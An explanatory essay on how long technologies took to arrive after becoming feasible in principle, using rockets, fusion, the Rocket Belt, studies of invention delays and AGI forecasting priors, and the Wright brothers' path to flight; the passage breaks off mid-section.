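# How long technologies feasible in principle took to arrive, with and without a blueprint

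## What does "feasible in principle" mean, and what counts as a blueprint?

People often have good reason to think a technology is possible years, sometimes centuries, before anyone can build it. This was true of powered flight throughout the nineteenth century. Historians and forecasters study how long such waits last, partly to help predict when future technologies will arrive. One of these is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person at no greater cost. A natural guess is that the wait is shorter when builders start with a design than when they have to search for one.

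Two nuclear technologies cast doubt on that guess. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in December 1938, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb less than seven years later, in July 1945. Physicists understood fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, by the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a grid. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a report by the EU's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy, counts 83 devices that five leading powers are running, building or planning, and finds that none of the five has demonstrated a complete power plant. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems says its demonstration reactor is "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*), but experts still disagree about when commercial plants could follow.

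Both technologies had a basis in physics and designs on paper. Whether a design shortens the wait therefore depends on what kind of design we mean and when we say the wait begins and ends.

### Two ways to know that something is possible

A technology is feasible in principle when known physics permits it or when something in the world already does the same job, even if no one can build it yet. The evidence comes from calculation or from an existing example.

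Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, supplied the standard example of calculation in 1903. His equation relates the speed that a rocket can gain to the speed of its exhaust and to the ratio between its mass with full tanks and its mass with empty ones:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

Because of the logarithm in Tsiolkovsky's equation, each extra unit of speed multiplies the required mass. Reaching an orbit that needs about 8 kilometres a second with hydrogen and oxygen, which give an exhaust speed of about 4.5, requires a full rocket roughly six times as heavy as the empty one, before allowing for air resistance. Gunpowder gives perhaps 1 kilometre a second, which raises the ratio to about three thousand, more than any real structure could achieve. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuels would work for space travel. Epoch AI's *The missing half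 of AI futurism debates* (2026) counts 41 years from his argument to the first rocket in space. Its other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years early.

The engineer Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering, which means using established physics to work out a lower bound on what later tools could make. In a passage in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he observes that engineers of the early twentieth century understood the physics of rockets well but lacked the metalworking and expertise to build large ones. He has described the method's subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", a phrase that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. The method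 can't show when a technology will arrive, since physical laws such as Tsiolkovsky's equation contain no dates. Epoch AI concedes this, and also that it selected its examples and that a list of failures might be gloomier. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern draws a similar conclusion from the history of start-ups, finding that forecasters are often right that a technology is possible and will be wanted, but are much worse at predicting when it will arrive.

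An existence proof is something already in the world that does what people want the technology to do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* discusses the two most famous examples, birds for flight and brains for intelligence. People could see from birds that flight was possible without having any theory of lift. They could learn much less from birds about how to build a flying machine, and Kokotajlo argues that such examples can badly mislead builders about difficulty. Evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient mechanisms even where a crude one would work. Before 1903 observers could not explain how buzzards soar without flapping, and there is still no full theory of flapping flight, yet aeroplanes flew with fixed wings, using far more energy than any bird. So a long list of unexplained features in the natural example is poor evidence that the artificial version is far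 away. Kokotajlo treats flight as only weak evidence about AI because it is one case, and he would like to see others examined.

An existence proof also shows only that what the example does is possible. A reader commenting on the online essay *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* joked that fusion is a little over eight minutes away, the time sunlight takes to reach the Earth. The Sun does show that fusing nuclei releases energy. But it holds its fuel together with the gravity of about 330,000 Earth masses, and a hydrogen bomb holds its fuel together only very briefly. Neither does the job of a power station, so the case that fusion power stations are feasible rests on calculation and experiment.

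### Three tests for a blueprint

People use the word "blueprint" loosely. *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* says fusion has a blueprint, and lists it alongside settled physics and a worldwide consortium with tens of billions of dollars. The definition should exclude money and political will, because a sound design can go unbuilt. A commenter on the essay cites Hitler's Breitspurbahn, a planned railway with rails three metres apart, which needed no dramatic new technology but was never built.

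On a stricter definition, a blueprint is a design that someone wrote down before the thing worked, and that passes three tests:

- Effect: did the designers know which physical effect the machine would use?
- Configuration: had they specified an arrangement of parts that calculation said would work?
- Distance: could they list the remaining tasks and measure how far they stood from the goal?

Clarke's satellites pass all three tests. The effect was radio relay. A satellite that circles the Earth once a day stays above the same point on the equator, and Newton's laws fix the height of its orbit. The main missing part was a launcher, and the shortfall could be measured. The best rocket of 1945, the German V-2, reached about 1.6 kilometres a second, while a launch to that orbit required more than 10.

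A design that passes one or two of the tests is a partial blueprint, and some partial blueprints are more complete than others. In *Not even wrong* (2020), the technology analyst Benedict Evans recalls an essay by Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, who said that by the late nineteenth century he had everything about flight working except the engine. Maxim knew the effect and could measure the distance by how much power his steam engines produced for their weight. He had no engine that closed the gap and no way of knowing that internal combustion would. Evans remarks that waiting for something unknown to turn up "is not a plan". The car phones of the late 1940s were further from a full blueprint. Radio was clearly the right effect, but the equipment filled the boot of a car and a city's airwaves could carry only dozens of calls at once. In 1947 nobody could specify a system that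 would serve millions.

Where no design passes any test, work is search-driven: people try many candidates without a theory that says which will succeed.

A technology can pass the distance test and still be a long way off. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists three conditions for usable fusion energy. Engineers must heat the fuel past its ignition point, which for deuterium is above 100 million degrees Celsius, sustain the reaction until it releases more energy than it took to start, and then turn that energy into something useful such as electricity. These conditions are clear, but nobody has yet met all three.

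All three tests have to use what was known at the time, because in hindsight the route that succeeded always looks like a plan. Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reprints a remark by Wilbur Wright from a March 1909 newspaper, more than five years after he first flew. "No airship will ever fly from New York to Paris," he said, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. Covering that distance in four days means flying at under 40 miles an hour, about the speed of his own machines. Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927 in thirty-three and a half hours. Wilbur was right to focus on the motor but misjudged what it would do, in part because he seems to have assumed that aeroplanes would not get faster.

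### When a wait begins and ends

The wait for a technology can begin with the idea, proof that it is possible, a blueprint, or serious effort (meaning staff and money). It can end with a first demonstration (however impractical), practical use (when people choose the technology because it does a job better or more cheaply than the alternatives), or wide use. These four starting points and three endpoints give twelve possible waits for one technology.

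The table shows how much the waits differ for the Bell Rocket Belt, a backpack that lifted its wearer on jets of steam. Each wait ends with the first free flight, on 20 April 1961. The dates come from Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Belt*.

| Starting event | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Idea: a rocket belt in a Buck Rogers story | 1928 | 33 years |
| Proof of possibility: the Army's "jetvest" lifts a man for a few seconds | early 1950s | about 10 years |
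| Design: Wendell Moore's first sketches at Bell | 1953 | 8 years |
| Serious effort: Army contract to develop the belt | August 1960 | 8 months |

The longest of these waits is about fifty times the shortest, and all of them are accurate. The choice of end event matters as much. The Army paid for the belt as transport for soldiers, and it never reached practical use in that role, so the 65 years since its first free flight are only a minimum for that wait. As entertainment, the belt reached practical use within about four years, in a James Bond film and with a touring display team.

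The starting date for mobile phones is also hard to choose. Evans, in the first version of his essay (2017), argues that they reached the stage of the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane in the 1970s, when engineers had both a method for reusing radio frequencies from one small area to the next and the chips to run it. Counting from the first car phones instead adds about thirty years to the wait. Each case below therefore has dates on this scheme and names its starting and end events, so readers who prefer different events can recalculate the wait.

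### The Wright Flier and the Rocket Belt

Evans wrote both versions of his essay against two lazy arguments, that a new machine is only a toy and that people said the same about aeroplanes. Both can be true, but neither predicts anything. He argues that what matters is whether the builders know what to change next, and he compares two machines that flew almost the same distance. The Wright Flier's longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight*. The developed form of the Rocket Belt covered 860 feet in 21 seconds.

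The Flier had wings, so its engine had only to overcome drag, a fraction of the machine's weight. Bigger engines and metal in place of wood and fabric each bought more range and more load, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel six years later. The belt had no wings, and its thrust had to match its whole weight for every second in the air. For a hovering rocket, Tsiolkovsky's equation becomes one about time:

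hover time = (exhaust speed ÷ g) × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The belt's thrust and burn rate imply an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre a second, which makes the term in brackets about 100 seconds. A 21-second flight then uses up about a fifth of the take-off weight in fuel. Evans reckons that half an hour would take almost two tonnes, which is the burn rate multiplied by the time. His figure is far too kind to the belt, because the extra fuel has to be lifted as well. If the pilot and the empty belt weigh about 110 kilograms together, two tonnes buys some five minutes, and half an hour would take millions of tonnes. These are rough sums, but anyone at Bell could have done them, and Evans is right that "we knew it in 1962". Decades of work have changed little. A Houston group in the mid-1990s got the time up from about 20 seconds to about 30,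 according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Ill-Fated History of the Jet Pack* (2015), where a curator calls the belt "a technological dead end".

However, only the rocket was a dead end, since a person could also fly with a different kind of engine strapped on. In 1967 ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave Bell thirty million dollars for a pack with a small jet engine, which has much less to carry because it draws in air as it flies. Invention & Technology reports that the pack could stay up for as long as twenty minutes, with a range in miles. It was also very loud and weighed 170 pounds, and budget cuts ended the project. Evans's verdict that no foreseeable development could rescue the belt is therefore right about rocket propulsion but wrong about strap-on flight in general. So a technology is best defined by the job it does, and a blueprint by the physical effect it uses to do that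 job.

His account of the Flier is also too strong. He writes of "a very clear and obvious path" to something better, which is hard to reconcile with Wilbur Wright's opinion in 1909. In his more careful 2017 version, the path from 1903 ran for a few decades, until piston engines reached their limit, and jets then had to come from somewhere else.

Evans also describes other kinds of roadmap. With some, the sensible response is to wait twenty years. Anyone who trusted computer chips to keep improving could see that pocket computers would eventually be useful, but that Apple's Newton, a handheld of the 1990s, was too early. Other roadmaps stop short of the goal. Evans's example in 2020 was the self-driving car, which machine learning had taken from not working at all to working "pretty well but not well enough". He suspected that the last 10% might take 90% of the effort and might need something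 new, as Maxim had needed a different engine.

By February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service had reached 14 cities by September. Driverless service therefore proved achievable in those cities, but we can't tell from the ride counts whether the 2020 approach was enough or something new was needed. In 2020, even a well-informed observer could not have told whether that approach had reached its limit or was only progressing slowly. Evans had estimated the share of the work remaining, but there was no measured quantity to check his estimate against.

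## How long do inventions usually take once they are possible?

The Rocket Belt took 8 years to go from first sketches to free flight, and we can judge whether that was quick or slow only by comparing it with other inventions. Several people have collected dates for groups of inventions, and their results seem to disagree. In the largest collection, most inventions arrived within 50 years of becoming possible. In another, the typical ambitious goal took 75 years. Most of the disagreement comes from when each author counts the wait as starting and ending.

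### Could people have built it earlier?

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, published the largest study in May 2026. He gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a list of 190 inventions and asked how much earlier each could have appeared. He asked for an "earliest plausible" date, when somebody might just have managed to build it, and a "straightforward" date, when building it would no longer have been very hard. He got dates for 166 of the inventions.

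Of those 166 inventions, 64% (about 106) appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% (about 149) appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date. The 43 or so that meet only the second measure might have been made more than 50 years sooner, but only with difficulty. So for about a quarter of the list, whether the inventions came late depends on how much brilliance we expect of inventors.

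The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, finds the result reassuring because it means useful technologies tend to arrive quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane, for instance, came about 15 years after its earliest feasible date. Tabarrok also points to calculus and the telephone, which several people came up with at about the same time. We would expect such simultaneous discoveries if inventors act soon after the last obstacle goes, and this evidence doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. But a 50-year band is wide, so although it can help a historian judge whether an era wasted its opportunities, it is much less useful for predicting whether a technology will arrive in five years or forty.

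Potter also found that a missing component, material or sufficiently accurate way of making something held inventions back more often than a gap in scientific understanding did. If the usual obstacle is a part that nobody can make yet, a blueprint is less valuable, because even a sound design can only identify the missing part.

Nobody can check Potter's dates against a record, because they describe events that never happened. But Potter put his prompt and the full output for each invention online, so readers can test the reasoning on cases they know well. Hindsight is harder to remove, because Claude's training data includes the design that worked, and Claude can look up when its parts became available. An inventor of the time didn't know which parts to look for and might have had all of them without realizing it. Potter's list also contains only inventions that exist, so it can't show how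 often people had every part they needed but never built the invention.

About 17 of the 166 inventions came more than 50 years after even the straightforward date. Tabarrok lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, as somewhat less so. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons began to adopt anaesthesia only in 1846. Nicolas Appert was preserving food in sealed, heated bottles by about 1810, half a century before Louis Pasteur's work explained why the food kept.

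Tabarrok asks whether these cases have a pattern and leaves the question open. One possibility is that the stethoscope and canning, at least, needed nothing that had just become available, so nothing prompted anyone to try them. People look for uses for a new engine, but they have no such prompt to look for new uses for a sheet of paper.

### What has to be in place before the clock starts

In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, sets two conditions that an invention has to meet before its delay needs explaining.

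1. It must be technically possible. The science has to exist, and so do the components, the materials and the manufacturing techniques. Skyscrapers needed cheap steel girders, and bicycles needed precise gears, chains and bearings.
2. It must have a market, meaning that someone can make it at a price that others will pay. Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, but without a market it went nowhere.

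Crawford counts a technology as an invention only once it is practical to use. He considers early light bulbs, which burned out too quickly, and early threshing machines, which kept breaking down, to be interesting prototypes. By that standard, the Rocket Belt was also a prototype.

Once both conditions hold, Crawford still expects a delay. Someone has to have the idea, find time and money, and then try many approaches and discard most of them. How long this takes depends on how many people do research, how quickly they hear of each other's results, how big the opportunity is, and whether society disapproves. In the 1600s, for example, people still frowned on labour-saving machines. Because research has grown and communication has sped up, he expects delays to have shortened. He isn't surprised by a delay of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or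 nineteenth century, or centuries for an earlier one.

His examples of normal waits are of very different lengths:

- Several years passed between the first popular smartphones and the first successful ride-hailing apps.
- More than a decade separated Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin in a mould from Howard Florey's laboratory turning it into a drug.
- More than 50 years separated Thomas Newcomen's steam engine from James Watt's.
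- Many centuries separated the spindle from the spinning wheel.

Potter's figures fit this picture reasonably well, but the picture is hard to prove wrong. Crawford writes that he can't immediately think of a gap his model fails to explain. One of his readers objected, with some justification, that the model is less useful because social context can explain away any delay. Crawford used to be puzzled that navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to read the flags, so he counted the wait from a much later date. The correction was probably right. But if we look for missing preconditions only when a wait seems long, we will end up believing that all waits are short. Tabarrok has also noticed that further research often turns up a precursor that an apparently late idea needed.

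### Davidson's eleven goals

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used past inventions to make a rough starting estimate of how long AGI might take, which he fed into a forecasting formula. One of his reference classes is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and that experts think feasible. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years.

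The dates are in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. It has ten entries, and the one for DNA has two end dates. Counting those separately gives 11 waits with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78, which match Davidson's figures.

| Goal | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: first bomb | 15 |
| Understanding DNA | 1927: its role in heredity unknown | 1957: biologists grasp how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
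| Antibiotics | 1900: mostly folk remedies | 1962: most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no controlled powered flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: more than 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Fundamental physics | 1895: electron unknown | 1970: standard model of particles and forces | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
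| Periodic table | 1789: Lavoisier defines an element | 1871: Mendeleev's table | 82 |
| Reading and editing DNA | 1927: as above | 2020: fast sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
| Solar power | 1881: first solar panel | 2017: 2.6% of world electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712: first commercial engine | 1860: 80% of US power | 148 |

The waits for steam, solar power and computing start when a working machine already exists, and the wait for electrification starts with its rollout, so these four measure how long a technology took to spread. Their median is 108 years. The other seven have a median of 69 years, but even these depend heavily on the choice of end event. The wait for flight is 69 years because it ends at the Moon landing. If it ended at the Wrights' first flight in 1903, it would be three years.

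Several entries also fit Davidson's description poorly. No physicist in 1895 was trying to build the standard model, and the engineers who switched on the first general-purpose computer were not aiming for three billion internet users. Davidson concedes part of this when he writes that fields may do better by exploring freely than by pursuing a goal fixed in advance. If so, a list of science's achievements overstates how often scientists achieve what they set out to do.

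Davidson warns that he chose his examples because they had succeeded and left out many failed attempts. To allow for this selection bias, he divides his cautious estimate of the yearly chance of success by three. He argues that the bias is limited because a hopeless field would probably not keep attracting researchers for decades, and because experts regard AGI as feasible.

Fusion power tests both reasons. Researchers have worked on it for decades and experts think it feasible, but it is still unfinished and isn't on the list. If the list included five attempts that never succeed, the median would rise from 75 years to about 88. With eleven, one for each success, it would be at least 148 years, the longest wait in the table. Nobody knows how many to add, because people write fewer histories of failed projects.

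### One invention on several clocks

Potter's result and Davidson's can both be true because they count from different starting points. Suppose people start work on a machine 60 years before its last missing part becomes available, and finish it 15 years afterwards. The wait is 75 years counted from the start of the work, but 15 counted from when all the parts are available. Potter counts only from when the parts exist. Davidson counts the wait for AI from 1956, when researchers began trying, and most of the waits on his list also include years in which something essential was missing.

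Antibiotics show the difference. *How Is Science Done?*, a textbook chapter, dates their conception to 1910, probably because Paul Ehrlich's Salvarsan, a synthetic drug for syphilis, went on sale that year. Florey's team at Oxford cured infected mice with penicillin in 1940.

| Starting event | Start | End | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors have little beyond folk remedies | 1900 | 1962: most of today's classes on the market | 62 years |
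| Robert Koch publishes a way to grow pure bacteria on a solid surface | 1881 | 1940: penicillin cures mice | 59 years |
| Serious effort to find drugs that kill germs | 1910 | 1940: penicillin cures mice | 30 years |
| Fleming notices the mould | 1928 | 1940: penicillin cures mice | 12 years |

The wait for penicillin was 30 years from when people began trying, or 12 from when Fleming had the mould in a dish in 1928. Chemists spent much of the 18 years in between testing synthetic compounds, many of them dyes, and had no theoretical reason to expect a mould to do better. A stricter judge could say the necessary parts were available much earlier, because moulds that kill bacteria are common and any well-run laboratory might have spotted one after Koch's paper of 1881. The 1881 and 1928 dates are illustrations, not Potter's own, but the 47 years between them show why he asked for both an earliest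 plausible date and a straightforward one.

*How Is Science Done?* also gives conception and realisation dates, for 18 inventions. The shortest wait is about a month, for medical X-rays, and the longest is 56 years, for photography. The median is between 15 and 16 years, about a fifth of Davidson's, partly because the list includes the roll-on deodorant and instant coffee, and partly because it generally stops at the first working product. The list has nuclear energy taking 26 years, from 1919 to 1945. Davidson starts in 1930 and gets 15 years, and counting from the discovery of fission gives less than seven.

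The five ideas in the textbook's list that date from after 1940 all took ten years or less, while the median for the older ones is 25 years. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Crawford's expectation that invention has sped up, because the list includes only finished inventions, the latest of them finished in 1982. An idea from 1964 that needed 40 years could not have appeared in a table drawn up in the 1980s, so the recent entries are bound to look fast. Any list of only finished inventions, including Potter's, has this fault.

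Some technologies have no clear end date either. In 1952 Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits. An IBM machine recognised 16 words ten years later, and by 1976 Carnegie Mellon University had a system that handled 1,011. Dictation software was on sale by 1990, but it was clumsy, and people did not routinely talk to their phones until after Apple released Siri in 2011. Counting from 1952, speech recognition took 24 years if the standard is a thousand-word vocabulary and 59 if the standard is use by ordinary people. Weather forecasts and contact lenses also improved gradually, with no clear year in which either became good.

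### How long a field takes to get going

Measuring from the start of serious effort leaves out the earlier years of little or no effort. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied those years in ten academic fields that each aim to develop a technology. For each field, they picked the year in which someone first deliberately explored the technology and the year in which the field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and people without relying on a small group of researchers or funders. They also recorded, year by year, whether each of 29 conditions held, such as the existence of an early prototype.

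Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits (engineered networks of genes) took 5 years. Lab-grown meat took 63 years, counting from about 1950, when the Dutch researcher Willem van Eelen took up the idea. The other six took 16 to 26 years.

The waits are measured to when a field is secure, which can be long before the technology arrives. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* dates fusion to 1955, when several countries admitted to having reactor programmes, though Snodin and Kinniment are unsure of the exact year. They date AI to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which is also where Davidson starts counting. They date quantum computing to 1996, two years after the discovery of Shor's algorithm, which a quantum computer could use to break widely used codes. The algorithm gave governments a reason to pay for the work, so it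 affected something like Crawford's second condition.

The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge its problems. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, and the same person judged both the conditions and the year the field became secure, so the two judgments may match more closely than they should. According to the project's *Overview*, they also collected data on reusable spaceflight but left it out because most of the development happened outside universities. Company-led technologies may follow a different course.

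Researchers usually produced practical designs and early prototypes in the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining. Two fields had still not become self-sustaining 31 and 40 years after they began, and both lacked prototypes and met resistance from mainstream scientists. One aims to reverse human ageing. The other is atomically precise manufacturing, the building of objects molecule by molecule, which Eric Drexler did most to promote. Drexler published detailed calculations for such machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, so the field had designs on paper. Two failures are too few to show what a field needs, and Snodin warns that he and Kinniment probably knew of both through circles that favour very ambitious ideas. Still, calculated designs did not make this field self-sustaining, while working prototypes seem to have helped others become so.

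## Did the Wright brothers have a blueprint for powered flight?

Flight, like atomically precise manufacturing, had a design on paper long before anyone built a working machine. In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley sketched a craft with a fixed wing, a tail and a separate means of propulsion, 104 years before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane. When the Wrights started work in 1899, they had the outline of a design but no reliable way to calculate whether it would fly. By early 1903 they had something close to a full blueprint, most of which they had produced themselves.

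### What Cayley knew

A bird's flapping wing holds the bird up and drives it forward at the same time, and many would-be inventors had tried to copy it. Cayley used separate parts for the two jobs, a fixed wing for lift and something else, such as a propeller, for thrust. His sketch also had a vertical tail for steering and a horizontal one to keep the nose level. He flew a model glider along these lines in 1804 and published his reasoning in 1809 and 1810. His work satisfies the effect test because he knew which physical effect would hold the machine up.

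He couldn't show that any particular arrangement would work. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, notes that Cayley never described an aircraft's motion mathematically and so had no quantitative basis for his designs. Nineteenth-century builders estimated lift with a rule of this form:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here k is the Smeaton coefficient, a measure of how hard moving air pushes on a flat plate. The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The accepted value of k was 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour), but the true value is about 0.0033, so a builder who got everything else right would still overestimate lift by about 50%. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal published the first systematic table of lift coefficients in 1889.

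Cayley's scheme also fails the distance test. He knew that he needed a much lighter engine, but he left out control. A stable aircraft returns to level flight by itself after a gust, whereas a controllable one responds readily to its pilot, and more of one usually means less of the other. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, explains in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* that Cayley and his successors neglected control because they experimented almost entirely with unpiloted models. Such models can't fly unless they are stable, and the experimenters assumed that a piloted machine would need the same quality. Cayley therefore had a partial blueprint that omitted one of the hardest remaining tasks.

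### Engines without control, and gliders without engines

Hiram Maxim focused on engine power, spending £20,000 on a four-ton steam machine that Bradshaw and Lienert describe in *The Invention of the Airplane*. In 1894 it ran down an 1,800-foot track, rose about two feet, broke a guard rail and came to a stop. Maxim blamed the lack of a suitable engine, but his engines had just lifted the machine. He had no tested way to balance or steer it once it left the rails.

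Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, got further with models. His unmanned steam-powered craft flew more than half a mile in 1896. He then enlarged the design to carry a man and gave it a 52-horsepower petrol engine, but it fell into the Potomac River on both launches, in October and December 1903. Bradshaw and Lienert say that Langley drew up engineering blueprints and handed them to workmen, and that the results were often weak and unstable. These were blueprints in the everyday sense, but neither calculation nor trial had shown that the full-size frame was strong enough or that a pilot could balance it.

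Lilienthal took the opposite approach and learned to glide before adding an engine. From 1891 he made many successful flights, steering by swinging his body. This worked in straight glides, but in 1896 he lost control of the glider's pitch, the up-and-down movement of its nose, and died in the crash. His British follower Percy Pilcher completed a triplane with a petrol engine in 1899, according to Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane*. Pilcher also died in a glider crash, before he could fly the triplane.

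By 1899, a careful reader could find a sensible aircraft layout, a table of lift coefficients and a strong way to brace two wings together, which the engineer Octave Chanute had borrowed from bridge design. Petrol engines were also getting lighter. Culick argues that only the Wrights saw how much of the control problem remained unsolved.

### What the Wrights did between 1899 and 1903

The brothers worked on control first. Wilbur had watched birds and thought of twisting an aircraft's wings in opposite directions, so that one side lifted more than the other and rolled the craft back to level. In August 1899 he tried this on a five-foot kite, which also had a movable horizontal surface to tip the nose up or down. An afternoon of flying it convinced him that both ideas worked.

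The brothers next had to work out lift. Their 1900 glider had a wingspan of about 17 feet and had to carry a 145-pound pilot. They used Lilienthal's table to choose its size, but they had only two equations for three unknowns (the speed, the slope of the glide and the wing's angle to the air). The missing equation describes the forces that tip the nose up or down, and none of the early inventors wrote it down. Culick infers that the Wrights guessed the speed and solved for the other two. At Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, they flew the glider mostly as a kite and measured its pull with a spring balance. The wings had to tilt at nearly 20 degrees to hold a man up in a 25-mile-an-hour wind, while the brothers had expected about three.

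They built a larger glider for 1901, with a wing curve closer to Lilienthal's. According to NASA, they measured only a third of the lift they had predicted from his data. Wilbur went home doubting that anyone would fly in his lifetime. The error could have been in k, in Lilienthal's table, or in the differences between his wings and theirs. A third glider would have taken another year and would not have separated these causes, so the brothers looked for a way to test wings alone.

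The Wrights first tested Lilienthal's lift data with a wheel mounted flat on a bicycle, with a small curved wing and a flat plate fixed to its rim. They rode through Dayton to make a wind. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* explains that they set the wing at an angle where, according to Lilienthal's data, its lift should exactly balance the push on the plate. The wheel turned, which meant the wing gave less lift than predicted. But the conditions were hard to control, so they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box 16 inches square with a fan at one end.

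In the tunnel they tested model wings they had cut and hammered from thin sheet steel. One instrument compared each wing's lift with the push of the same airstream on flat plates, so errors in k and wind speed cancelled out. Another measured the ratio of lift to drag. Counts of the models vary. NASA counts between 100 and 200 in the quick tests of October 1901, while *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* counts more than 200 shapes in the preliminary tests and 57 in the thorough ones. Bradshaw and Lienert say the brothers measured the lift and drag of fifty wings in three weeks.

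Accounts also differ on where the error lay. Smithsonian's *The Wright Brothers* says the tests proved Lilienthal's calculations incorrect, while NASA reports that the kite and glider flights had already convinced the brothers that the accepted value of k was wrong. Lilienthal does not seem to have been mainly to blame. Correcting k from 0.005 to 0.0033 cuts the predicted lift to two thirds, but the glider had produced only one third of the original prediction, so something else had halved the lift. The wing's shape was part of the reason. The 1901 wings were about 22 feet long and 7 feet from front to back, and a short, deep wing lifts less well than the long, narrow kind Lilienthal had measured.

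The 1902 glider had wings 32 feet long and 5 feet deep, with a shallower curve. The brothers had not tested that exact wing in the tunnel, but by then they understood how lift and drag changed with shape well enough to choose it. Smithsonian reports that they made nearly a thousand flights with it. They met a problem that the kite had not revealed. When the pilot twisted the wings, the side with more lift also had more drag, and the glider could swing round and slide into the ground. A fixed vertical tail did not cure this, but a movable one did, and it gave the brothers control about all three axes.

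The Wrights still needed thrust, and they reasoned that a propeller blade is a wing travelling in a spiral. Each part of the blade meets the air at a speed and angle that depend on its distance from the hub, the rate of turning and the forward speed of the aircraft. With their wind tunnel tables, they could calculate the force on each part and add up the forces to find the thrust, so they didn't have to build and try a long series of propellers.

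The engine followed from another calculation:

engine power = (weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio) × airspeed ÷ efficiency of propellers and chains

The finished aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. It would have needed about 11 horsepower if its lift was eight times its drag, it flew at 30 miles an hour, and the propellers and chains passed on two thirds of the engine's power. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 6, Culick's figure for the 1900 glider, it would have needed 15. The brothers had planned a lighter machine and calculated that they needed about nine horsepower from a 180-pound engine, according to the University of Texas at Austin. No manufacturer would supply one, so they designed their own, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, helped them build it. It gave about 12 horsepower. These rough figures suggest that the engine would have been too weak for an aeroplane with wings like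 those of the 1900 glider.

On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four flights, the first lasting 12 seconds. *The Wright Stuff* (strategy+business, 2015) reports that the flights covered less than 1,500 feet in total and had five witnesses. By 1905 they were flying 24 miles at a time.

The Wrights' design of early 1903 comes much closer than Cayley's to passing all three tests. They knew the effect, had calculated lift, drag and thrust for a specific machine, and could list what was left to build, including an engine of specified weight and power. The design falls short on balance, which they had established by gliding rather than calculation. They spent most of the four years producing this design and only about one building and flying the machine.

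### Why their search was so quick

Gary Bradshaw, a psychologist who studies invention, has tried to explain why the Wrights did in four years what others had failed to do in decades. He and Marsha Lienert dismiss several popular answers because other inventors also worked in teams, ran short of money, built light structures or learned on gliders. They accept that the Wrights' concern with active control was unusual, but say it can't account for the work on wings and propellers. They think the main difference was the Wrights' method of search.

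Most inventors built a complete craft, tested it, and changed something, which Bradshaw and Lienert call searching the design space. They list nine features that early builders varied, including the number of wings, the span and the position of the tail, and multiply the options together to get 12,960,000 possible designs. A builder whose craft flew 80 feet couldn't tell which feature had helped, and gusts also affected the distance. In 1896 Chanute tried to speed up the search with a glider whose six pairs of wings he could move around, and after much rearranging it flew 188 feet.

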